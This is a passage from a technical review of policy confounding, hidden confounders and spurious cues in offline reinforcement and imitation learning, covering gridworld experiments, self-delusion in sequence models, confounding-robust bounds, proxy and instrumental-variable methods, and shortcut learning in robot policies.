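A policy can also make a useless variable sufficient (Proposition 2). In the example that Suau and colleagues call "Watch the Time", an agent walks through a grid to a goal worth +1 and loses 0.1 for every pink cell it steps on. It observes its location and the number of steps it has taken. If nothing in the environment is random and the policy always takes the same actions, the step count determines the location. The agent can then ignore its location and choose actions from the step count.

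The step count is not part of any minimal representation, because an agent that sometimes acts differently could be anywhere after six steps. But under the fixed policy, the step count alone is a complete $\pi$-Markov representation. The example follows experiments by Xingyou Song and co-authors, in which game-playing agents used the timer and background clouds as clues to the next action. In a deterministic game, a sequence of past actions can serve the same purpose, which is another reason a policy can rely on its own earlier actions.

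### Experiments with agents that explore

Suau and colleagues trained agents in three gridworlds and tested them in versions that force them off their usual path.

| Gridworld | Information needed | Why the best policy makes it redundant | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The signal, seen only at the start | The route matches the signal | Ice moves the agent to the other route |
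| Key2Door | Whether the agent has collected the key, which it must work out from past locations | An agent near the door always has the key | The agent starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | The agent's row, shown in every observation | The agent never leaves the top row | A diversion forces the agent into the bottom row |

In Diversion the agent sees the full state, so policy confounding doesn't require anything hidden.

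The experiments compared two algorithms, each over ten random seeds. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) trains only on steps that its current policy has just collected. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) applies Q-learning to random samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of recent steps, including some from earlier versions of the policy. In all three gridworlds, PPO's return in the changed version rose early in training, then fell as the agent settled on one path. DQN still performed optimally in both versions long after its policy had settled.

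The difference depended on how much old data DQN kept. With a buffer of 100,000 steps in the Frozen T-Maze, it still handled the ice. With 10,000 steps, its return on the ice fell, because recent runs along the same two paths had pushed the early exploration out of the buffer. DQN normally stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. When Suau and colleagues kept 10% of its actions random to the end, it handled the ice even with the small buffer. PPO also held up when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. These measures worked in Diversion too, but failed in Key2Door.

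To check that the PPO agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues gave the network the same sequence of observations twice, once with the signal's colour switched, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. At the start of training, the colour made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect at the top right of the maze, near the goals. That effect had faded away by 100,000 steps, while the effect at the starting cell grew.

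The order of events matters as evidence because a network can also fail to use a signal when remembering it is hard. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) reports on imitation learners in a T-maze whose corridor cells all look the same, so nothing along the way reveals the cue. With a two-bit cue, six of eight training runs kept it through a 5-cell corridor, one through 20 cells and none through 40. The agents in the Frozen T-Maze, however, had learned to use the signal before they stopped using it.

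Suau and colleagues describe the gridworlds as teaching examples and leave open how much policy confounding matters in realistic settings. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) offers indirect evidence from a larger system. MuZero plans with a model that it learns from its own experience, and this model was poor at evaluating unseen policies. The model may have dropped variables that MuZero's own policy made redundant, but it could also be inaccurate because it lacked data on other policies.

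### The advantage function as a partial remedy

PPO is a *policy-gradient* method: it raises or lowers the probability of each sampled action in proportion to a weight. The weight can be the action's value $Q(s,a)$ or its *advantage*, which is $Q(s,a)$ minus the average value $V(s)$ under the current policy. Both give the same expected update, but practitioners prefer the advantage because it makes updates less noisy. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) argues that using the advantage also weakens habits when training uses small batches.

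The argument assumes that the network estimates the average value from a reduced representation $\Phi(s)$, while $Q(s,a)$ comes from the returns that actually followed. Let $p$ be the share of a particular state and action among all the steps that look the same under $\Phi$, and let $\tilde{Q}$ be the average value of the other steps in that group. The group's average is then $V(\Phi(s)) = p\,Q(s,a) + (1-p)\,\tilde{Q}$, and subtracting it from $Q(s,a)$ gives

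$$A_\Phi(s,a) = (1-p)\,\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde{Q}\big).$$

A step that makes up nearly all of its group gets a weight close to zero, and a rare step keeps almost the full difference.

Suau works this out for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Location 6 is next to the door, and moving right from it opens the door if the agent has the key. The representation contains only the location.

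| Probability of choosing the best action | Visits to location 6 with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In every row, $Q$ is 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on values therefore reinforces the move to the right with full weight on every successful visit, but it gives the same move without the key zero weight and so does not correct it. With advantages, the successful move in the last row has almost no effect, and the move without the key has a weight more than 150 times as large.

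The table also suggests why random actions failed to help in the earlier Key2Door experiment. With two possible actions, replacing 20% of them at random still leaves the best one in place 90% of the time. At that rate, random steps rarely carry the agent the length of the corridor without the key, and fewer than one in a thousand visits to location 6 happen without it. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier version of the task hid the key from the agent.

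Suau trained PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, in the three gridworlds with ten seeds each. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and changed versions, but agents trained on values did badly in the changed ones. PPO had failed earlier even though it uses advantages by default. Suau attributes this to most implementations rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which makes the tiny weights large again. In Key2Door, agents passed the test only when trained without the rescaling. Larger batches helped the value-trained agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

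In the Frozen T-Maze, the value-trained agents settled on one route per signal, while the advantage-trained agents kept using several. An agent that varies its routes keeps encountering cases where its location does not reveal the signal. Training on the advantage may therefore help partly by keeping the data varied. It can't do this in offline learning, where the data are fixed.

There are two further obstacles to using the result offline. The equation holds only if the estimate of $Q$ comes at least partly from observed returns for the full state. If a network that ignores the key also estimates $Q$, neither term accounts for the key. The weighting also needs examples of the agent reaching the door without the key, and a log from a settled policy may contain none. Suau says the advantage doesn't guarantee a causal representation, and draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

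### A log from one settled policy

Suau and his co-authors let all these agents choose their own actions during training instead of using fixed logs, so the consequences for offline learning are an inference from the theory.

Suppose a log contains a million runs of the maze by a policy that has settled on the upper route for green and the lower route for purple. Every recorded history includes the signal. After the first move, a rule that uses only the location predicts every logged action correctly, and so does a rule that uses both the location and the signal. The two rules have the same behaviour cloning loss, so which one the network learns depends on its architecture and training. It is probably more likely to learn the location-only rule, because the location is in the latest observation and the signal is several steps back.

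The rewards don't distinguish these rules either. Every run ends at the correct goal, so a value function that ignores the signal fits the logged returns exactly. The log contains no agent on the upper route after a purple signal, so any value the network gives that state is an extrapolation. Pessimism may not prevent the error, because conservative Q-learning penalises unusual actions in logged states, and this state isn't among them.

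An offline learner is worse off here than the PPO agents, which encountered mismatched routes and signals early in training, before they lost the use of the signal. The offline learner never encounters them, and more runs by the same policy add none. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a related offline case, in which two branches lead to different final rewards but the learner can't tell them apart without a richer representation or longer training segments. The problem also affects methods that deliberately group states by how similar they are under a given policy. According to *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), such a method can reach the lowest possible training error on a log with missing transitions without improving its representation.

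Even a closed-loop test can miss this shortcut. A maze policy that ignores the signal earns the full reward as long as it stays on the logged paths, and fails only when its own error or an outside disturbance moves it to the other route. The heater's copying rule, in contrast, fails soon after it takes control, because demand changes regardless of what the heater does.

Some random actions in the log would help, but how many are needed depends on the learner. The heater needed more than 11% because its sensor was unreliable. The maze's signal is always right, so a learner with unlimited data and capacity would benefit from using it even if only a small share of steps were mismatched. If the agent is on the "wrong" route in 1% of logged steps and then crosses to the correct goal, a rule based on location alone goes wrong in at most that 1%. A limited network may never learn to correct so small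 an error. The logging policy must also use the signal itself. If it too relies on location alone, its mismatched runs end at the wrong goal, and behaviour cloning copies them because only the reward of −1 marks them as mistakes.

### Logs that mix many policies

Combining logs from several policies should make a learner less likely to rely on the shortcut. Suau and colleagues prove that if, in the states two policies both visit, the first takes only actions that the second also takes, then the first never needs more variables than the second. Combining logs widens the range of actions and states, so a learner needs at least as many variables to fit the combined data as to fit any single log.

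Whether combining logs from several controllers helps depends on how the controllers differ. If twenty controllers all take the upper route after a green signal, their combined log is no better than a log from one of them. If half the runs come from a controller with the opposite habit, an agent on the upper route is equally likely to have seen green or purple, so its location no longer reveals the signal. If only 5% of the runs come from that controller, location still predicts the signal correctly 95% of the time. Of the standard types of test data that *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines, "expert" datasets are probably the most exposed to this problem, because they come from one final policy that never explores. "Replay" datasets should be safer because they contain everything an agent did while learning.

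Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ran the closest experimental test in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which extended Fujimoto's experiment with paired agents. They trained a version of DQN on Atari games for part of its usual time and then froze its policy. A copy with identical weights continued to learn, but only from games that the frozen policy played. The copy's score collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games, although it had started with a good policy. When the copy instead learned from a frozen replay buffer, which held data from a series of policies, the collapse was slower but otherwise similar.

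More random actions by the data-collecting agent narrowed the gap between the active and passive learners, as did training the passive learner partly on its own data. The gap shrank substantially when that data made up 10–20% of the passive learner's training batches, and disappeared when it made up half.

These results fit the prediction that mixed data are safer than data from one policy, but Ostrovski and colleagues explain them differently. They argue that the network generalises too freely and misjudges actions that are rare in the data, which can happen without it ignoring any variable. In another experiment, the passive learner shared all the active agent's layers except the last, trained only its own last layer, and did as well as the active agent. The shared layers determine which states the network can tell apart, so this result fits either explanation. The experiments did not measure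 which inputs the networks had stopped using.

Much larger mixtures can work well. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that offline agents trained on DQN's logged data outscored the fully trained DQN in many Atari games. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that their own results differed because of dataset size. The logged data held 200 million steps from the whole of training, while their replay buffer held one million.

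More varied training data can also harm learners that estimate values. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must reach the centre of a cross from four starting points, each with a different background colour. Along the best paths, the colour perfectly predicts the right move, and a PPO agent trained this way failed when the background was white. The correlation disappears if the agent trains on every combination of position and colour that it can reach. But the learner often has poor value estimates for the extra states, and fitting wrong targets can create new false correlations. In a larger gridworld, agents that explored more generalised worse than agents that explored less but estimated values more accurately.

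Those agents learned online, but added variety can also make offline learners perform worse. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that adding data from other tasks lowered the scores of three offline algorithms, by more than half on a simulated humanoid, even though the original data were kept. The same additions improved TD3, a standard algorithm with no special safeguards for offline use.

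## How unrecorded reasons for logged actions mislead the learner

In the maze, the log contained the signal that the learner could ignore, but a log can also omit information that the logging policy used. A doctor may choose a treatment because a patient looks worse than the chart suggests, and never write that impression down. If the impression reflects how ill the patient is, the illness is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the logged action and its outcome.

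### The heater's rewards

The demand for heat is a hidden confounder in the heating example. Suppose the heater earns a reward of 1 when it matches demand and 0 when it doesn't. The controller always matched demand, so every logged action earned 1, and the average logged reward, $\mathbb{E}[r \mid h, a]$, is 1 for any history $h$ and action $a$ in the log. A learner that treats this average as the value of the action will rate both settings equally in every situation.

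Now take a history in which the sensor disagrees with the previous action. By the earlier calculation, someone who then follows the sensor succeeds with probability 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h, a = \text{sensor}] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a = \text{sensor})] \approx 0.32.$$

To see where the gap of 0.68 comes from, write $d$ for the demand and average over it:

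$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h, a] = \sum_d r(d,a)\,P(d \mid h, a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a)] = \sum_d r(d,a)\,P(d \mid h).$$

The controller chose each logged action to match the demand, so the action shows what the demand was. Actions chosen by the learner add no information about the demand beyond what is already in the history.

Pessimism doesn't solve this problem, because both actions are common in the steps where the two inputs disagree. The penalty in conservative Q-learning would break the tie in favour of the more frequent action. The controller kept the previous setting in 68% of these steps, so the learner would also keep it.

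The corrected probabilities still hold only for logged histories. They favour the previous action by 0.68 to 0.32 because a controller with access to the demand chose it. Once the learned policy runs the heater, the history contains actions chosen without that information, so correcting only for the current action is not enough.

### Delusions in sequence models

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse what happens when a model trained to predict an expert's actions and observations starts to choose the actions itself. They describe an error called *self-delusion*, in which the model treats its own past actions as evidence about the task, as if an informed expert had chosen them.

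Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows the prize's location $\theta$ always opens the box containing it. A model trained on the expert's choices $a$ and the outcomes $o$, but not on $\theta$, correctly predicts that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

If the model has to choose, it picks a box at random. It then conditions on that choice as it did on the expert's, and predicts the prize with certainty:

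$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1.$$

The right answer treats the choice as an intervention, which leaves the probabilities of the two locations unchanged:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac12.$$

In the heating system, the unrecorded demand causes both self-delusions and the errors of a value learner trained on confounded data, although Ortega and colleagues describe the two problems as unrelated. The errors do arise at different points, since a value learner misestimates the value of the logged actions during training, whereas the box model predicts the log perfectly and makes errors only when it acts.

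A delusion can reinforce itself over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If the model pulls lever 3 first and gets nothing, that failure is a third as likely if lever 3 is best as if it isn't. But an expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it is best. A model that counts its own pull as an expert's therefore multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3 = 2, so its probability that lever 3 is best rises from 20% to 33% after a failure. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability falls to about 8%.

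Each version had three runs of twenty rounds. The version that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong lever in two of its three runs. In one of those, it pulled the same lever for the last 18 rounds, although that lever paid out only five times in total. The version that treated its actions as interventions was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of every run.

### Treating generated actions as interventions

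The remedy changes how the model updates its probabilities for the hidden task:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The corrected version drops $P(a \mid \theta)$, the evidence from the action itself, and keeps the evidence from the action's result. The model then draws a possible task from these probabilities and acts as the expert would in that task. This procedure, called *Thompson sampling*, converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

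In the heating system, past actions affect neither the demand nor the sensor, so treating the previous action as an intervention has the same effect as deleting it from the input. In a hospital, the model's input still needs to include the drugs a patient has received, but if the model itself chose a drug, it shouldn't treat that choice as evidence that a doctor had seen a reason to give the drug.

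Computing the corrected probabilities requires a causal model that includes what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues show that a network can learn these probabilities without an explicit model if an informed expert is present during training. The network acts, and the expert reveals what they would have done. Training penalises the network for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the run continues from the network's own action. This resembles the expert labelling that reduces compounding error, but when information is hidden, the expert's answers are still needed even with a perfectly flexible network and unlimited data.

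A fixed log doesn't contain these answers. If the network opens box 1 in a run where the expert opened box 2, the rest of that run no longer applies. Other runs in the log start with box 1, but in those the prize was in box 1. Ortega and colleagues leave the offline case as an open problem and argue that any solution needs assumptions about the hidden confounder.

No delusion arises if the sequence has no latent confounder. For example, if the box model's input includes the prize's location, its choice of box adds no information about it, and conditioning gives the same prediction as intervening. The effect is small when the observations nearly reveal the missing information. With a heating sensor that is right 99% of the time, the best predictor follows the sensor whenever it disagrees with the previous action, so the learned policy no longer gets stuck.

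The same analysis applies to decision transformers and other models that condition on a desired return, because choosing the target is an intervention. Suppose the log comes from machines with either high or low payouts, and doesn't record which. High returns in the log came mostly from high-payout machines, so a model given a high target will act as if its machine had high payouts. This differs from copying a lucky run, because the high returns here had a real cause, the type of machine, which setting a high target doesn't change.

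### The confounded Markov decision process

To estimate values despite hidden confounding, researchers need a model of how the log arose. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the *confounded Markov decision process*, which adds an unrecorded factor $u_t$ to the standard model. At each step, the environment draws $u_t$ from a fixed distribution, and then

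$$a_t = f_A(s_t, u_t), \qquad r_t = f_R(s_t, a_t, u_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f_S(s_t, a_t, u_t).$$

The logging policy $f_A$ responds to $u_t$, but the log contains only states, actions and rewards, so the learner must find a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ that doesn't use $u_t$. The environment draws a fresh $u_t$ at every step, so earlier values don't matter once the current state is known. This isn't true of the heater, where demand persists from one step to the next.

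Without further assumptions, the log doesn't determine the value of an action, but it does limit it. The logging policy took action $a$ in a share $P(a \mid s)$ of its visits to state $s$, and the log shows what followed. On the other visits it did something else, so the log can't show what $a$ would have earned. A worst-case bound assumes that on those visits $a$ would have earned the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$, and led to the worst possible next state. This gives a modified Bellman equation:

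$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a') \mid s,a\big]\Big) + \big(1-P(a \mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big).$$

Li and colleagues prove that the solution never exceeds the true optimal value if the model's assumptions hold and every action has some chance of occurring in every state.

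If only the immediate reward counts, the bound in the heating example is 0.32 for the sensor's action and 0.68 for the previous action when the two disagree. These probabilities are exactly right for logged histories, but a policy based on them would still copy the previous action and get stuck repeating it, because the guarantee doesn't cover a hidden factor that persists.

### A worst-case bound on twelve Atari games

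Li and colleagues built the bound into a deep Q-network, Causal-DQN, and tested it on twelve Atari games. A trained demonstrator saw the whole screen, while the learner saw it with some areas masked. In Pong, the mask hid the score and the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tended to aim at the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the masked data than they were.

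Each method trained for a million steps, with five random seeds. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1.

| Method | Mean score over twelve games | Points in Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-DQN | 1.04 | 21.0 |
| DQN trained on the demonstrator's play | 0.10 | −20.8 |
| The same with a memory network | 0.09 | −20.4 |
| DQN that played the masked games itself | 0.13 | −20.8 |

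Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the games, a large improvement, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from handling confounding. The DQN trained on its own play also failed, even though it had no confounded data, and Li and colleagues say that it usually began to improve only after three million steps. None of the other methods used pessimism. Causal-DQN's new targets give low values to actions that the demonstrator did not take, so they also push the learner towards imitation. A comparison with conservative Q-learning or behaviour cloning would help separate these effects.

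The setting also differs from learning on a fixed log. Causal-DQN collects new play from the demonstrator throughout training, and the detailed version of the algorithm mixes in random actions. The theory also requires the opponent's hidden paddle position to be drawn independently in each frame, but the paddle moves continuously.

With a stronger demonstrator, the mean score relative to the demonstrator was 0.55. In Boxing the method failed completely, because this demonstrator fought in the right half of the arena, which the mask covered. When Li and colleagues masked the left half instead, the learner matched the demonstrator's perfect score. A bound can't make up for a log that contains no useful information in the part of the state the learner can see.

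### An optimistic bound for a hopping robot

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use the opposite bound to speed up later training in the environment. They assume that whenever the logging policy did something else, the action in question would have earned the highest possible reward and led to the best possible next state. This yields an upper bound $\overline{V}(s)$ on the value of each state. During online training, the learner receives an extra reward

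$$\gamma\,\overline{V}(s_{t+1}) - \overline{V}(s_t),$$

which favours moves to states with a higher bound. Over a whole run these terms largely cancel, so they don't change which policy is best.

One of their tests uses the Hopper robot, whose state is 11 numbers. The logs contain about three million steps from policies of three skill levels that received all 11 as input, but the learner's input omits the angle of the thigh joint. The learner then trains for a million steps with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

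| Training method with the thigh angle hidden | Best average return |
|---|---|
| No extra reward | 1,450 ± 1,123 |
| Extra reward from conservative Q-learning's values | 1,096 ± 481 |
| Memory network, no extra reward | 2,432 ± 1,067 |
| Extra reward from the upper bound | 2,762 ± 836 |

Soft actor-critic reaches a return of about 3,500 with the full state. The upper bound recovered much of the lost return, although the results varied widely over five seeds (three for the memory network). But when Juliani and colleagues hid all four angles, the return was 305 with the bound and 304 without it.

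Across 18 combinations of robots and hidden measurements, the memory network's mean score relative to plain training was 1.93, against 1.29 for the bound. Its median was lower, 0.89 against 1.09, because it did very well on some simple robots and failed on more complex ones. Remembering past observations can therefore work better than a bound when the history reveals the hidden measurement.

The theory assumes a known maximum reward, a new hidden factor at each step, and a log in which every action has some chance of appearing in every state. In practice, Juliani and colleagues had to approximate the bound. They used a probability density because any single continuous action has probability zero, and they searched only nearby states for the best next one. The result may not be a true upper bound. An inaccurate bound can slow training but doesn't change which policy is best. A purely offline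 learner lacks this safeguard because it depends on the online phase.

### Proxies and instruments

Other methods use additional variables or assumptions to get a single estimate instead of a range. An invented hospital log illustrates the difference. Half the patients are severely ill, but the log doesn't record severity. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.5 for severe cases and from 0.7 to 0.9 for mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

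| Approach | Recovery if everyone gets the drug | Recovery if nobody does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages from the log | 0.58 | 0.62 | No hidden confounder |
| Worst-case and best-case bounds | 0.29 to 0.79 | 0.31 to 0.81 | The range of possible outcomes |
| Proxy variable | 0.70 | 0.50 | A recorded trace of severity |
| Instrumental variable | 0.70 | 0.50 | A chance influence on treatment, and an equal effect on all patients |
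| Truth | 0.70 | 0.50 | |

The averages make the drug look harmful. The bounds contain the true values, but they overlap too much to show which choice is better. A policy that maximises the worst-case result would withhold the drug, because the lower bound is 0.31 without it and 0.29 with it. The bound guarantees that policy a minimum result, but doesn't guarantee that it makes the right choice.

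A *proxy variable* is a recorded quantity that carries information about the hidden factor. Suppose a nurse notes each patient's severity and is right 90% of the time, whatever the treatment or outcome. Among treated patients, 37.8% recovered with a note that said "severe" and 20.2% recovered with one that said "mild". If $x$ and $y$ are the shares who recovered and were truly severe or mild, then

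$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0.378, \qquad 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.202,$$

so $x = 0.40$ and $y = 0.18$. The same calculation shows that 80% of treated patients were severe. Their recovery rate was therefore 0.40/0.80 = 0.5, and that of mild cases was 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. Weighting the two groups equally, as in the whole population, gives 0.70. The equations have no unique solution if the nurse is right only half the time, because the notes then contain no information about severity. Proxy methods state this requirement as an *invertibility condition*, and they usually combine several proxies so that nobody has to know the error rates in advance.

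*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) applies the idea to systems with a hidden context that can persist over time. The method uses proxies among the recorded variables to correct the expected reward, and combines the corrected reward with a learned transition model. That model averages over contexts as they occurred under the logging policy, so it doesn't separate the effect of an action from the reasons for choosing it. The method assumes finite sets of states and actions.

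An *instrumental variable* changes the action but is unrelated to the hidden factor, and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose a rota assigns patients by chance to one of two doctors, who give a drug to 60% and 40% of their patients. The recovery rates across all of each doctor's patients are 0.62 and 0.58. The two groups are equally ill on average, so the difference of 0.04 comes from the first doctor giving the drug to 20 percentage points more patients. The drug's effect on the recovery rate is therefore 0.04/0.20 = 0.20.

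Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use earlier history as the instrument for imitation from a fixed log. In their example, an airline's experts set profit margins using knowledge of seasonal demand that the log omits. Fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know either, then shift the actual prices. If $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $u^o_t$ what only the expert knew and $u^\varepsilon_t$ the noise that nobody knew, the logged action is

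$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t.$$

The noise also affects the recorded states, so behaviour cloning mistakes some of it for the expert's intention. Shao and colleagues assume that noise from at least $k$ steps ago is unrelated to the current noise. The history up to that point, $h_{t-k}$, can then serve as an instrument, and they look for a policy $\pi_h$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

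Shao and colleagues' algorithm first learns to generate the latest $k$ steps from the older history, then fits the policy to the generated data. With 40 expert runs of 500 steps, it earned more reward than the rival methods in a ticket-pricing simulation and on three simulated robots. Behaviour cloning did little better than random in the pricing task. The advantage shrank as $k$ rose from 1 to 20, because older history predicts the present less well. Users must also know $k$, or an upper limit on it. The noise must add to the action, so Shao and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for much of health care.

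The instrument removes only the noise that the expert didn't see. The policy still has to infer the expert's private knowledge from the history, including the expert's past actions. In the heating system, the controller's actions contain no noise, so the method has the same target as behaviour cloning, and copying the previous action still gives the most accurate prediction.

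## How uneven and merged datasets create false cues

The way people collect a log can create false cues even when the log records everything that matters. One cause is *imbalance*, where the log has few situations in which a cue and the true reason for an action point to different actions, so a policy that follows the cue makes few errors in training. Another is *fragmentation*, where people merge datasets that differ in both surroundings and tasks, so a policy can identify the task from the surroundings.

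### When the telling cases are rare

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, built a small imbalanced dataset on purpose. A robot arm has to take a particular book off a shelf. If nothing lies on top of the book, the arm can pull it out horizontally. If another book lies on top, the arm has to pull vertically, or the other book falls. They recorded 120 demonstrations:

| | White background | Dark background |
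|---|---|---|
| Nothing on top, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

The two pulls are equally common. A policy that checks for a book on top is right in all 120 cases, while one that pulls horizontally in front of white and vertically in front of dark is right in 100. Only the 20 demonstrations in the lower left cell distinguish the two rules. If that cell held 2 demonstrations and the dark-background cell held 58, the background rule would be wrong in only 2 of the 120 cases, or less than 2%. It would still fail in use whenever a book lay on top in front of a white background.

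The checking rule always has the lower training loss, but imbalance reduces how much a network gains by learning it. Without any input, the two pull directions are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the background reduces this to 0.54 bits in the actual dataset and to 0.11 bits in the version with 2 telling cases. Once a network uses the background, checking the other book can lower its loss by at most that remaining amount. The same arithmetic applies to any loss averaged over the log, including the regression in conservative Q-learning.

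Ten times as many demonstrations in the same proportions would not change these figures. A flexible network that trains for long enough should eventually fit the cases that distinguish the false cue from the real cause, as expected in Spencer's Easy regime, but Codevilla's driving policies stalled more often as their training logs grew.

### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

Agia and colleagues used about 90% of the bookshelf data to train a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. They tested it in front of the white background with slightly different arrangements of the other books, and it succeeded in 44% of runs. It often pulled horizontally even though a book lay on top.

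To find out which demonstrations were responsible, one could delete each in turn, retrain and test again, but this would take over a hundred rounds of training. An *influence function* estimates the effect from a single trained network. Let $(s,a)$ be a step in a demonstration and $(s',a')$ a step in a test run. The influence of the first on the second is

$$I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^\top \,\big(\nabla^2_\theta L\big)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a),$$

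where $\theta$ are the network's weights, $\ell(s,a)$ is the cloning loss on the demonstrated step and $L$ is the loss over the whole dataset. The last two factors, with the minus sign, give the direction in which the weights would move if that step counted slightly more in training. The first factor converts this movement into a change in the log-probability of the action that the policy took.

The score of a demonstration $\xi$ adds up these influences and weights them by how each test run $\tau$ ended:

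$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

$R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and $H$ is the number of steps. A demonstration therefore gets a low score if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. When the arm pulls horizontally and the upper book falls, demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background get lower scores.

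Using 25 test runs, Agia and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the demonstrations and retrained the policy. It then succeeded in 21 of 25 runs (84%), up from 11. The removals mainly corrected the balance of the data. For example, removing 40 of the 60 horizontal pulls would leave a white background paired equally often with either pull.

Three other ways of choosing demonstrations did not solve the problem:

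- Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to tell states in successful runs from states in failed ones, then keeps demonstrations that resemble the successes. The failures had a book on top, so the classifier apparently took that book as the sign of failure. Filtering on this basis removes the vertical pulls that the policy needs.
- DemInf uses no test runs and favours demonstrations whose actions are varied overall but predictable from the state. It preferred the horizontal pulls, which differ less from one another, and brought almost no improvement.
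- CUPID-Quality averages the influence score with a penalty for demonstrations that have erratic influences. It made the same mistake as DemInf, although it did best on tasks where some demonstrations were simply clumsy.

An uneven log can also make a policy drop a good strategy altogether. In another experiment, 80 demonstrations slid a box under a shelf and 40 picked it up and moved it first. The trained policy always slid the box. When Agia and colleagues changed how weight was distributed inside the box, sliding failed in every run. Filtering the demonstrations by influence raised success to between 84% and 88%, while Demo-SCORE could not be applied because it had no successful runs to learn from.

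The method requires running a faulty policy, so a learner that has only the log can't use it. It also can't supply missing cases. If the bookshelf data had contained no vertical pulls in front of white, no choice of demonstrations could have trained the policy to ignore the background. Filtering can also make a policy worse, as removing almost any demonstrations did on one simulated task.

### When the background identifies the task

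Complete separation of this kind is common in merged datasets. A *vision-language-action model* is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually train such models by behaviour cloning on recordings from many laboratories. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million episodes. Each laboratory has its own robot, room, cameras and list of tasks, so a policy can often recognise the laboratory from the image and infer the likely task without using the instruction.

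Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, show this with three policies trained on the collection. All three were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset, but they consistently picked up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in another.

Ordinary tests can hide the problem because they use the same scenes as the training data. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. *APT* (2026) gives the example that when a drawer is in view, the instruction is very likely "open the drawer" or "close the drawer".

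To measure how fragmented a collection is, Xing and colleagues convert the first image of each episode into a list of numbers, using pretrained vision networks, and scale each list to length 1. The *diversity* of sub-dataset $D_i$ is

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D_i}\big[e^{-t\|x-y\|^2}\big]}.$$

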